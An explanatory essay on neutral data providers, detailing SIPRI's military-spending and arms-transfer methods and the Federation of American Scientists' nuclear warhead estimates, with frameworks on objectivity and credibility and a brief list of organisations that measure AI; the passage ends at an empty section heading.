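# Neutral data providers before AI: nuclear arsenals, climate models, Our World in Data, and what they show about measuring AI

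## What a neutral data provider is and which AI organizations are compared with earlier ones

A neutral data provider is an organization whose numbers people use even when they disagree about policy. Governments that argue over arms spending cite the same figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and governments that argue over emissions cuts start from the same climate projections. These organizations have little or no official power over the governments that use their numbers.

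Neutral data providers are needed because those who know the facts best often have a reason to hide or slant them. A defense ministry gains from secrecy about its arsenal, and a company gains from a flattering account of its product. Yet people negotiating an arms treaty or a law on AI have to agree on how many warheads exist or what an AI model can do, even if they want different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of what AI developers know about their products remains proprietary, and that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share how they build models or assess risks. Together with gaps in the science, this leaves policymakers in what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act early on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

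This definition depends on who uses the numbers, so a provider can meet it and still have policy views of its own. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, publishes the standard public counts of nuclear warheads and also argues for particular nuclear policies. Under other definitions, that advocacy might make it less neutral.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a data source neutral may mean that it has no stake in the result or that it does not campaign for policies. They may also mean only that its method gives the same answer whoever applies it.

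Whether a data provider has a stake in its results is separate from whether others can reproduce them. A carmaker that crashes its own cars under a fixed protocol has an obvious stake, but a rival following the same protocol should get the same measurements. A retired general with no employer or cause to promote might rely on a hunch that nobody else could reproduce to estimate how many missiles an enemy has.

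The philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) draws similar distinctions in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, where she separates eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to another. One of them, detached objectivity, forbids using values in place of evidence, so wanting a claim to be true must not count as evidence for it. Having no stake in the result helps somewhat, but people can still hope for a result that gains them nothing. Another sense, value-neutral objectivity, means taking a considered middle position across the range of values in a dispute. Refusing to advocate policies is a cruder standard, because an organization can stay silent on policy and still pick questions that favor one side.

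Procedural objectivity is the closest match for the neutral method. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test, which gets the same score from anyone who grades it with the same answer key. The rules remove the grader's judgment, but someone still chose what the test would cover and set the pass mark. Similarly, one count of a country's warheads may include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and another may leave them out, and both counts can be reproducible.

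Douglas also rejects the ideal of research free from all values. Researchers have to decide which errors would be worse, and Douglas thinks hiding these decisions only prevents anyone from examining them. An analyst estimating the size of a secret arsenal faces this choice, because overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of harm.

### Four jobs: compiler, estimator, tester, assessor

Providers also differ in how they get their numbers. A compiler gathers figures that others have published, as the website Our World in Data does with statistics on health, energy and other topics. An estimator infers a figure that somebody is hiding, such as the number of warheads in Russia's arsenal. A tester measures the thing directly, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, does when it runs new cars into barriers. An assessor judges what a body of research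 shows, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for governments with published climate research. A single organization may do more than one of these jobs.

The distinction matters because an outsider has to check different things in each case. A reader can trace a compiler's figure back to its source, and can ask a second laboratory to repeat a test. Neither check is possible for an estimate of something secret. Unless the secret comes out, the best support for such an estimate is what Douglas calls convergent objectivity, where several independent routes lead to the same result. Douglas warns that the routes may not really be independent. Two estimates of a missile force based on the same satellite photograph will share its errors.

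Assessment depends on argument among experts, and therefore on who takes part. According to Douglas, participants need enough shared competence to argue usefully, but very similar people may agree only because they share a bias, and no procedure removes this tension.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Even reliable numbers can go unused. The usual terms for explaining why come from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued that science is more likely to influence action when people find it salient, credible and legitimate, all three together. They had explained the idea at greater length in a working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002).

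The working paper develops the three terms from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. Because they work in different institutions, the scientist may well answer a question that the official never had to decide. Salience is the relevance of information to a choice somebody actually faces; a farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must decide whom to believe. Credibility is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. If a second official has different interests, the two officials may disagree about whether the experts framed the problem fairly and listened to the right people. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was unbiased and considered the concerns of those it affects. Legitimacy is hardly an issue with one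 user, but a neutral data provider cannot avoid it because its users disagree by definition.

All three depend on the audience's judgment, and audiences differ. State officials may trust a geological survey's study of an aquifer because other geologists reviewed it, while local landowners dismiss it because the surveyors don't know the land. Few users can check the science themselves, so they go by things like who took part, how the work was done and whether the organization has been right before. Cash and colleagues add that credibility can change over time, as users find out whether the scientists' predictions came true.

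Their central claim is that an effort can fail if it falls below the threshold for any one of the three qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience. Its main intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

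Raising one quality can also lower another. If experts let officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but critics may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility but risks producing work nobody needs. Including more people to make the process fairer can raise the same suspicion, and can reframe the issue so much that it no longer matters to one of the audiences. Involving different people at different stages can partly avoid these problems. The US National Assessment of climate change first had regional groups help set the agenda, then left the analysis to a narrower set of experts.

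The qualities can also reinforce each other. In southwest Nebraska, farmers who pump from a shrinking aquifer worked with state managers to choose the questions for a computer model, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists supplied the modeling and peer review, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. A district manager and a county farm adviser, who each answered to several of these groups, carried messages among them. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer had no such links. By the late 1990s, their managers were ready to restrict pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

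Cash and colleagues drew on case studies in water, El Niño forecasting, farm research and fisheries. These are a fair basis for a list of things that go wrong, but a weaker one for a general theory. They do not say how much of each quality is enough, and they admit they found no formula for balancing the three criteria. This makes the scheme hard to refute, because whenever officials ignore a study, one can conclude afterwards that some quality fell short. The scheme has lasted anyway, and *From regional climate models to usable information* adopts the three criteria as its working definition of when model output is fit for use in decisions.

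### Porter on why numbers replace personal trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asks why modern governments so often insist on figures when an expert's word might serve as well. Porter argues that numbers produced by public rules substitute for personal trust, and that people demand them most where institutions are weak or under suspicion. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance", since members of a close group can rely on each other's judgment but strangers want rules they can inspect.

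American accountants are one of Porter's cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgment. Regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, largely prevailed. The accountants set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them. Porter saw this attachment to rules as a sign of weakness, since a stronger profession could have kept its discretion.

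The same thing happened to the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to challenge the calculations, and the Corps had to explain its methods in ever more detail. A worse dispute arose inside the government when the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said that the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits should decide the matter, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. It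 led to pressure for uniform methods across agencies, and economists were brought in to apply them.

The Kings River dispute shows that numbers don't always settle arguments. Having two sets of numbers made the argument worse, and the agencies lacked a method independent of both of them.

Experts can also earn trust without strict rules. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing Porter's book in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), cites the Victorian actuaries who fended off standardized accounts for insurance firms by appealing to their own skill and judgment. High-energy physicists, who have far more prestige than Porter's accountants, rely heavily on what they know of one another as researchers. Ravetz also observes that people who work on environmental risk now argue openly about the values and assumptions in their calculations, and that the field is stronger for admitting to them. This conflicts somewhat with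 Porter's account, in which weak professions cannot safely admit to using judgment.

Porter explains why people ask for numbers, but not whether the numbers are right. Ravetz illustrates the difference with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s, whose supporting calculations he thinks had no basis in reality. An organization without official power is in much the same position as the accountants. Nobody has to defer to it, so we would expect it to rely on published rules. A compiler or a tester can do this, but an estimator of secret arsenals has to use judgment at almost every step. Porter's argument alone does not explain how such an organization could gain people's trust.

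### The AI organizations

Several organizations now do these jobs for AI. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, publishes data on AI trends. According to its *Making sense of AI*, its databases cover investment, chips, data centers and estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI also evaluates new models itself.

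METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own and is best known for measuring the length of the tasks they can complete. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, sometimes before the developer releases them.

Two groups of experts produce assessments. The first writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The countries that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the more than 100 experts who wrote it had full discretion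 over the content. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated in June 2026. The second group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts first met in March 2026. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Oweke, describes the panel's mandate to draw on existing research for annual reports on the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, with shorter thematic briefs in between.

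## SIPRI: military spending and arms transfers from open sources

SIPRI publishes yearly figures on how much countries spend on their armed forces, which countries send weapons to which, and how much the largest arms companies earn. It uses open sources, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain. Governments release much of this information, but each in its own format and with its own omissions. SIPRI therefore mostly compiles existing information and estimates figures missing from the official record.

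### Who runs SIPRI and who pays for it

In 1964 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed a peace research institute to mark the country's 150 years without war. A royal commission led by the disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal drew up the plan and recommended that the institute focus on armaments and ways to limit them. According to SIPRI's *History*, the Swedish parliament decided to establish it on July 1, 1966, as an independent foundation.

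The Swedish government still has considerable formal power over SIPRI. Under SIPRI's *Statutes*, the government appoints the chair and the seven to nine other members of the governing board, after the sitting board, the researchers and the staff unions nominate candidates. The board then appoints the director. The government also picks both auditors, and SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024* lists a Foreign Ministry official as one of them. But most of the people in charge are not Swedish. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) names a Swedish chair, the former prime minister Stefan Löfven, and seven members from other countries, including Ghana, Singapore, India and the United States. The director, Karim Haggag, is Egyptian.

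The Swedish parliament's core grant to SIPRI was 28.4 million kronor in 2025, about 25% of the institute's operating income of 112.6 million. Most of the rest came from grants for particular projects. The Swedish state's total share is higher, because ministries and public agencies also fund projects. In May 2025 the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs announced another 14 million kronor (*Government to increase support to peace and security research*, 2025). If all of that counted as income for the year, the two grants together would make up about 38%.

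Sweden's foreign policy probably helped other governments trust SIPRI even though Sweden was its main funder. The country stayed out of military alliances until it joined NATO in 2024, so it was on neither side of the Cold War. Alva Myrdal, in a passage reprinted in Science for Peace's *In memoriam* (1986), credited the international staff with keeping SIPRI independent. She was not an impartial judge, because she had helped to found the institute and her husband Gunnar chaired its board until 1973.

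SIPRI also takes money from governments that are at odds with each other. Its donors included the Chinese embassy in 2020 and Taiwan's defense ministry in 2023. Under SIPRI's *Policy on ethical Due Diligence on financial sponsorship*, which the board approved in 2016, managers avoid donors who try to steer results, as well as money that would drive SIPRI's agenda even if the donor didn't intend it to.

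SIPRI's use of open sources seems to deserve more weight than any of this. A Swedish minister who wanted a higher figure for Russian spending would have to persuade SIPRI to depart from published Russian budgets, and anyone who looked up the budgets could notice the discrepancy. According to an older SIPRI fact sheet, researchers accept data from government agencies and arms makers only if they can cite the source. Porter's argument that public rules stand in for personal trust fits this case well.

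Open sources give less protection against influence over which subjects SIPRI studies. The Foreign Ministry tied its extra 14 million kronor to work on disinformation in conflicts, migration, and climate and security, particularly in regions that interest Sweden. Some in the peace movement think funding has already changed the institute. *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (2025), an opinion piece that Radio Free reposted, complains that SIPRI has abandoned peace research for military security and that NATO governments provide most of its money. Haggag gives a related warning in the SIPRI (2026) yearbook, that peace research must avoid "serving narrow national security agendas". The opinion piece's complaint is about SIPRI's purpose, so someone who agreed with it could still use the spending figures.

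In April 2026, two years after Sweden joined NATO, the Russian state news agency TASS reported SIPRI's new spending totals without disputing them. This is limited evidence of trust, because TASS could lead with falling American spending and a 14% rise in Europe, which may have suited Moscow. Still, it suggests that Russian state media can keep using SIPRI's figures after the end of Swedish neutrality, at least for a while.

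### How SIPRI counts military spending

SIPRI's *Sources and methods* defines military expenditure broadly, to include spending on the armed forces, defense ministries, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. SIPRI counts pay, military pensions, operations, weapons purchases, research, bases and military aid. It leaves out civil defense and the costs of past wars, such as veterans' benefits. Aid counts as spending by the donor, but when a donor gives away weapons from existing stocks, SIPRI counts only the cost of replacing them, not their value.

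Researchers then look for figures in a fixed order. They start with official data from budgets, defense white papers, finance ministries and governments' replies to questionnaires. Next they use publications that quote official data, such as NATO and International Monetary Fund statistics, and finally specialist journals and newspapers. A network of outside experts sends in data on particular countries, typically for $150 to $500 a year.

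SIPRI treats a government's figures as accurate until it has convincing information to the contrary. It therefore doesn't have to judge each government's honesty, but a government can understate its spending and SIPRI will repeat the number unless someone finds good evidence against it. When a government releases nothing, SIPRI leaves that country's entry blank, so the world total omits several countries whose data ended years ago, including North Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

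Many governments do not publish enough detail for SIPRI to apply its own definition of military spending. In those cases, SIPRI uses the national definition and tries to keep it constant from year to year. The data are therefore better for following one country over time than for comparing two countries closely, though news reports often use them to rank the biggest spenders.

China is the hardest of the large military spenders to estimate. SIPRI starts with the official defense budget and adds items that China funds outside it. Published accounts covered some of these items up to 2019, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police and payments to soldiers leaving the forces, and SIPRI projected the 2020 figures from related budgets.

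Research spending takes more guesswork. SIPRI starts with the central government's science and technology budget and subtracts what goes to civilian agencies that disclose their spending. It assumes the rest goes to agencies with military or security roles, and counts 90% of it as military. The coast guard publishes no budget, so researchers counted half of its estimated 2015 spending, or 5.6 billion yuan, as military. They raised this figure in line with the growing number of ships, to 11.8 billion yuan in 2020. Other items have dropped to zero, including subsidies to the arms industry from 2010 and the army's business earnings from 2015.

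SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending is about 1.4 times the official budget in most years. For 2025 the estimate was $336 billion. If that ratio still held, roughly $96 billion lay outside the official budget, which is more than India's total military spending.

SIPRI's general rule is to base estimates on evidence, never on assumptions or extrapolation. Its estimate of China's military spending contains both, and SIPRI concedes that some parts, above all research, can only be "educated guesswork". But because SIPRI publishes the estimate item by item, a critic who thinks 90% is too high can put in another number and see how the total changes. In a 2006 report, the US–China Policy Foundation broadly agreed with SIPRI's list but added further items, such as more local government funding, and concluded that there was too little information for a reasonable estimate of the total. SIPRI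 thinks an imperfect figure is still worth publishing, though it agrees that a fully accurate one would require more openness from China. It revised its method in 2021.

### Constant dollars, and what spending cannot measure

To compare years, SIPRI adjusts for inflation using each country's consumer prices, then converts the result to dollars at the average market exchange rate of a single base year, currently 2024. Suppose a country spent 100 billion crowns in 2015 and 150 billion in 2024, while consumer prices rose by 25%. The 2015 spending equals 125 billion crowns in 2024 prices. At 10 crowns to the dollar, spending was $12.5 billion in 2015 and $15 billion in 2024, a real increase of 20%, not 50%.

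SIPRI adjusts for inflation using consumer prices because it wants to measure what a society gives up for its military. If weapons prices rise faster than consumer prices, a country will get less equipment than the real figure suggests. Market exchange rates distort comparisons between countries because they do not fully reflect price levels. A soldier on a low local wage adds few dollars to the total but may be as useful as one who costs five times as much. Changing the base year can also change how countries compare, because currencies move against the dollar by different amounts.

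SIPRI warns that military spending is an input and has no direct relation to military capability or security. For example, US spending fell by 7.5% in real terms in 2025, and SIPRI attributes much of the slowdown in world spending to American cuts in military aid. Aid counts toward the donor's total, so such a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the American armed forces became weaker.

### The trend-indicator value

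Prices are an even worse guide to the arms trade, because buyers and sellers often keep them secret and some weapons are gifts. SIPRI therefore measures deliveries with its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which represents the military resources transferred, regardless of price.

SIPRI bases the TIV on weapons whose unit production costs it knows. It values other weapons by comparing them with these on characteristics such as weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and year of production. A weapon already used by another country's forces gets 40% of the value of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has significantly refurbished it. SIPRI multiplies the value of each weapon by the number delivered and adds up the results by supplier, recipient and year.

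SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for arms transfers uses two deliveries of fighter aircraft from 2025 as examples. The United States delivered six new F-15s to Qatar, each worth 75 million TIV, so the delivery counts as 450 million. France delivered four second-hand Rafales to Croatia. A new Rafale is worth 55 million and a second-hand one 40% of that, or 22 million, so the delivery counts as 88 million. These figures don't measure what Qatar or Croatia paid, and SIPRI warns against comparing them with GDP, military budgets or sales values.

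SIPRI's arms transfer data cover major weapons such as aircraft, ships, tanks, missiles and large guns. They leave out small arms, most ammunition and most components, because there is too little public information to track them. Researchers learn of deliveries from trade journals, company reports, parliamentary records and blogs. These sources often conflict, so researchers have to judge what was delivered and when. SIPRI puts uncertain numbers in brackets.

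Sam Perlo Freeman of the World Peace Foundation, in *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (2018), called the database the most widely cited source on the subject and generally accepted as the most authoritative. But Perlo Freeman also found that SIPRI did not disclose its criteria for comparing individual weapons with the mostly American reference models. A single staff member decided the values, and nobody had reviewed them since the early 2000s. Readers could see, for example, that Russia's Su-30MK fighter had the same value as the American F-35, but not the reasoning behind it.

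SIPRI now lists the characteristics it compares, but not how much weight each one gets. If its value for the Su-30MK is too high, Russia's share of world arms exports will be too high in every year that it delivers the aircraft, but the trend in its deliveries of that aircraft will be unaffected. The trend-indicator value is therefore safer for tracking trends than for ranking countries whose shares are close.

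The alternatives had larger faults. Governments can report their trade to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but Perlo Freeman counted only 44 that did so for 2015, down from 126 in 2001. The US Congressional Research Service put Italy's deliveries in 2015 at $1.8 billion, half of the official European figure, and did not name its sources. The defense publisher Jane's charged for its data and kept its method private. SIPRI's database was free, and Perlo Freeman judged the TIV the best quantitative measure available, even though SIPRI did not disclose the comparisons behind it.

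### The newest figures

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP, according to the SIPRI yearbook, which also estimates nuclear arsenals. Spending rose 2.9% from 2024 after inflation, the eleventh yearly rise in a row. Spending in Europe rose by 14%. Ukraine spent the equivalent of 40% of its GDP, the largest share of any country. The figures for four of the eight biggest spenders, China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, are estimates.

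SIPRI compares arms transfers across five-year periods. Their volume was 9.2% higher in 2021–25 than in 2016–20. Russia's exports fell by 64%, and imports by European countries more than tripled. The table gives both measures for the five largest exporters.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Real change from 2024 | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | 42% |
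| France | 68 | +1.5% | 9.8% |
| Russia | 190 (estimate) | +5.9% | 6.8% |
| Germany | 114 | +24% | 5.7% |
| China | 336 (estimate) | +7.4% | 5.6% |

Ukraine became the largest importer, with 9.7% of the world total. At least 36 countries sent it major weapons, mostly as aid. A measure based on sales would leave out most of these transfers. The TIV counts a donated tank the same way as one that was sold, even though the tank itself never appears in the donor's military spending.

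### Keeping a long series going

The spending database now runs from 1949 to 2025, but for a long time its consistent data began in 1988. To extend the series back, researchers had to rely more on secondary sources, many of which used narrower definitions and left out military pensions. Joining the old numbers directly to the new ones would have created a false jump in spending.

SIPRI instead keeps the level of the better source and takes only the yearly percentage changes from the other. Suppose the better source starts in 1988 at 100, and an older one gives 76 for 1987 and 80 for 1988. Since 76 is 95% of 80, the combined series gets 95 for 1987. This works only if the missing items grew at about the same rate as everything else. SIPRI was unwilling to assume this for China, and publishes no estimate of China's total spending before 1989.

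The transfer data need similar care. SIPRI recalculates a weapon's value when new technical information comes out. When it changes the TIV system, it applies the change to earlier years as well. Otherwise a change of method could look like a change in the arms trade.

The ranking of arms companies, however, was interrupted. *SIPRI's arms producing and military services companies database* (Fleurant and Tian 2018), written by two SIPRI researchers, recounts its history. The ranking first appeared in the 1990 yearbook, partly to support work on converting arms factories to civilian production after the Cold War. By the end of the 1990s, interest in conversion had faded and funding had fallen. The 2003 yearbook had no ranking. SIPRI redesigned its method and brought the ranking back in 2004, but readers cannot directly compare the new figures with those in the 2002 yearbook. The ranking had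 depended on funding for a subject that donors lost interest in, which is a risk for any long series that relies on project grants.

The redesign left some problems unsolved. Companies disagree about what counts as an arms sale, and some publish no figure. Adding up their sales also counts some components twice. For example, the maker of an F-35's engine reports selling it to Lockheed Martin, which then reports selling the whole aircraft. Large arms companies also advertise their rank in their annual reports. This bothered the institute's researchers, so experts at a 2018 workshop suggested giving the ranking less emphasis.

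### The dispute over China's arms companies

In 2018 the ranking had no Chinese companies because data on them was lacking. Fleurant and Tian called this a serious gap and thought it safe to assume that several would rank high. When SIPRI later included Chinese companies, it drew the opposite complaint. In December 2020 it published figures for the 25 largest arms companies with available data, which sold $361 billion of arms and military services in 2019. Twelve American companies accounted for 61% of these sales and four Chinese companies for 16%, while two Russian companies sold $13.9 billion.

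DefenseMirror's *Chinese Analysts Question SIPRI data* (2020) reported that Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, called SIPRI's second-place ranking of China an overestimate that encouraged false talk of a "China threat". Song thought Russia probably still ranked second. Vasily Kashin, a military expert at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, objected that SIPRI had left out more than half of Russia's military enterprises.

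Part of this was a misunderstanding. DefenseMirror's headline denied that China was the second-biggest arms exporter, but the company figures include sales to a firm's own government, which are very large in China's case. The company ranking can therefore be right even if China is not the second-biggest exporter. SIPRI's transfer data put China fifth among exporters in 2021–25, behind Russia.

Kashin's objection is stronger, and SIPRI acknowledges that it lacks data on Russian companies. Its latest ranking, for 2024, includes only two of them, again for that reason. But better coverage might not put Russia ahead. Those two companies, one of them the huge state conglomerate Rostec, had combined arms revenues of $31.2 billion, against $88.3 billion for the eight Chinese companies on the list. To close the gap, the missing Russian firms would need to have earned another $57 billion, just over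 twice Rostec's own arms revenue.

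## The Federation of American Scientists: counting secret nuclear warheads

Most governments with nuclear weapons keep their warhead totals secret, and most have never published one. The figures in news reports and policy debates often come from a team of four at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in Washington, who infer them from budgets, treaty records, satellite photographs and officials' remarks. SIPRI, by contrast, can usually start its spending figures from a published budget. Occasionally a government releases its warhead total, which allows a disclosure check, a comparison that shows how far off the outside estimate was.

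### From an unauthorized estimate to the Nuclear Notebook

The count grew out of work at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig (1982) estimated that the American arsenal held about 26,000 warheads, a total they derived from various graphs of stockpile size. Two years later they published the first volume of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig, 1984), a 340-page reference book.

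Officials at the Energy Department, which makes the warheads, called Cochran and Arkin in to ask where they had found their numbers. Cochran recalled in *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*, a 2010 Lawrence Journal-World report, that the officials suspected a leak. But the researchers had worked from public records, including replies to Freedom of Information Act requests, transcripts of congressional hearings and budgets. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, praised the book as a victory for "private clarification" over "government obfuscation".

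A condensed version, *U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* by Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig (1984), split the total among 26 types of warhead. It listed 3,000 warheads for Trident submarine missiles, for example, and 100 for the Genie, an old rocket for shooting down bombers. Someone who knew more about one weapon could correct its number and keep the rest.

To keep the book up to date, Arkin and Robert Norris of the NRDC started a column called the Nuclear Notebook in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 1987. Hans Kristensen joined in 2001 and now leads the team. The NRDC supported the column until 2010, when FAS took over. In their 2015 history of the column for the Bulletin, *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest*, Norris and Kristensen credited its accuracy partly to how few people had written it, because experienced authors know where to look and whom to ask.

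Their records requests also revealed where the United States had kept nuclear weapons abroad during the Cold War. In 1999 and 2000, after a long effort to obtain a Pentagon history, the Notebook published the first overview of these locations. The Japanese learned from it that the United States had kept a large arsenal on Okinawa and bombs without their nuclear cores at air bases on the mainland.

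### Launchers, warheads and plutonium

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) draws on government budgets, speeches, parades and treaty declarations, as well as news media, think tanks, industry publications and commercial satellite images of the bases. The researchers check each figure against several sources and, where they can, against private conversations with officials. Readers cannot look up those conversations, so the warhead count is less open to inspection than SIPRI's spending data.

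Much of the work is counting launchers (the missiles and aircraft that can deliver a nuclear weapon) and multiplying by the number of warheads each probably carries. Norris and Kristensen (2010) give the arithmetic for the United States in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*. The navy had 14 missile submarines, two of them in overhaul at any time. The other 12 carried 24 missiles each, or 288 in all. At an average of four warheads per missile, that made 1,152. Land-based missiles added 500 warheads, bombers 316 and shorter-range weapons another 500, for a total of 2,468.

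Submarines and missile tubes are easy to count, but the figure of four warheads per missile is an estimate. An average of five would have added 288 warheads. Counting launchers also provides little information about warheads in storage. Norris and Kristensen estimated this reserve at about 2,600 warheads, roughly half of the military stockpile.

Treaty declarations used to reduce the guesswork in estimating Russia's arsenal. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Both countries declared their totals, and analysts used these to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers.

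The Notebook's estimate of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, 1,796, is higher than the treaty limit, but this doesn't mean Russia cheated. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while Kristensen and colleagues count the about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, because crews could load them quickly.

Counting launchers works badly for Russia's shorter-range weapons. Nearly all of those launchers can also fire conventional warheads, so assigning a nuclear warhead to each one would inflate the total. The US government has put the number of shorter-range nuclear warheads at anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000. The Notebook estimates 1,794 but says this figure "does not come with a high degree of confidence".

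China presents a similar problem. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but only about 620 warheads. Matt Korda, who co-writes the Notebook, helped find China's new missile silo fields in satellite images. A photograph of a closed silo can't show whether it holds a missile, or whether that missile carries a warhead.

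Another approach starts from a country's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. The stock limits how many warheads the country can build. If a warhead needs at least 4 kilograms of plutonium, for example, 600 kilograms is enough for at most 150 warheads. The country may have fewer, because it may hold some plutonium in reserve, use more than 4 kilograms in each warhead, or have too few missiles and aircraft to deliver 150. In a 2021 account of the method, SIPRI therefore treats fissile material only as an upper limit, and combines it with what is known about a country's weapon designs, forces and strategy.

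Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that estimates of 200 to 400 Israeli warheads are not uncommon, and attributes these inflated figures to the assumption that all the available nuclear material went into weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a web page since updated for 2026, estimate that Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. They put the stockpile at only about 90, based on the number of Israeli missiles and aircraft and on American intelligence estimates. For Israel to have 400 warheads, it would need to have made more plutonium than they estimate, or to use less of it per warhead than they assume.

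### Scoring the estimates

The United States has released far more information about its nuclear arsenal than any other country. The table's official stockpile figures come from the US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). They leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which appear in the last row. A plus sign means the outside estimate was too high.

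| Date of official figure | Outside estimate | Official figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (estimate published that year) | 26,000 | 23,459 | +10.8% |
| 1984 (later revision) | 23,717 | 23,459 | +1.1% |
| September 2009 (estimate of February 2009) | 5,200 | 5,113 | +1.7% |
| September 2009 (last estimate before release) | 5,100 | 5,113 | −0.3% |
| September 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | −3.2% |
| September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | +1.3% |
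| September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | −1.1% |
| Retired warheads, 2024 release | 1,336 | about 2,000 | −33% |

Part of the 1984 error came from a difference in definition, because the estimate of 26,000 included warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without them, the estimate was still about 8% too high. The researchers later lowered it to 23,717, and learned only in 2010 how close that was to the actual number.

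The release of May 2010 was the hardest test of the estimates, because until then the government had published yearly totals only up to 1961. Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* compared the official figure of 5,113 warheads with the researchers' February 2009 estimate of 5,200, a difference of 87. The official figure was for September 2009, and the stockpile had shrunk from 5,273 warheads a year earlier. If the decline was steady, the true number in February 2009 was about 5,200, which matches the estimate.

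FAS more often cites the estimate of 5,100 warheads, which was only 13 too low. Norris and Kristensen had just finished a draft of their 2010 column containing that estimate when the government released its figure, and the published column gives the official number instead.

Later releases were easier to predict because each gave the researchers a new starting point. One way to judge their estimates is to compare them with the last official figure. For 2013, that figure was 5,113, which was 6.4% too high, or twice the error that Norris and Kristensen made. For 2023, it was 3,750, just two warheads off, while the FAS estimate of 3,708 missed by 40. The Federation of American Scientists' 2024 article *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* presents this estimate as nearly correct. It was, but the stockpile had barely changed in three years, so the small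 error is weak evidence of skill.

The same release exposed a much larger error. FAS had estimated that 1,336 retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement, but the true number was about 2,000. Its researchers had expected the government to take warheads apart faster than it did. In 2013 they thought the pace was 300 to 400 a year, but in 2023 it was only 69. They had also overestimated how quickly the military was retiring warheads, so their 2013 stockpile estimate left out 154 that were still in service.

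The error in retired warheads may still affect the world total. The FAS table for 2026 puts the American backlog of retired warheads at 1,342. The backlog was about 2,000 in late 2023, so the United States would have had to dismantle nearly 300 warheads a year to reach that figure, over four times the 2023 pace. Unless dismantlement has sped up that much, the estimate of the total inventory is several hundred warheads too low.

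### What the checks do not test

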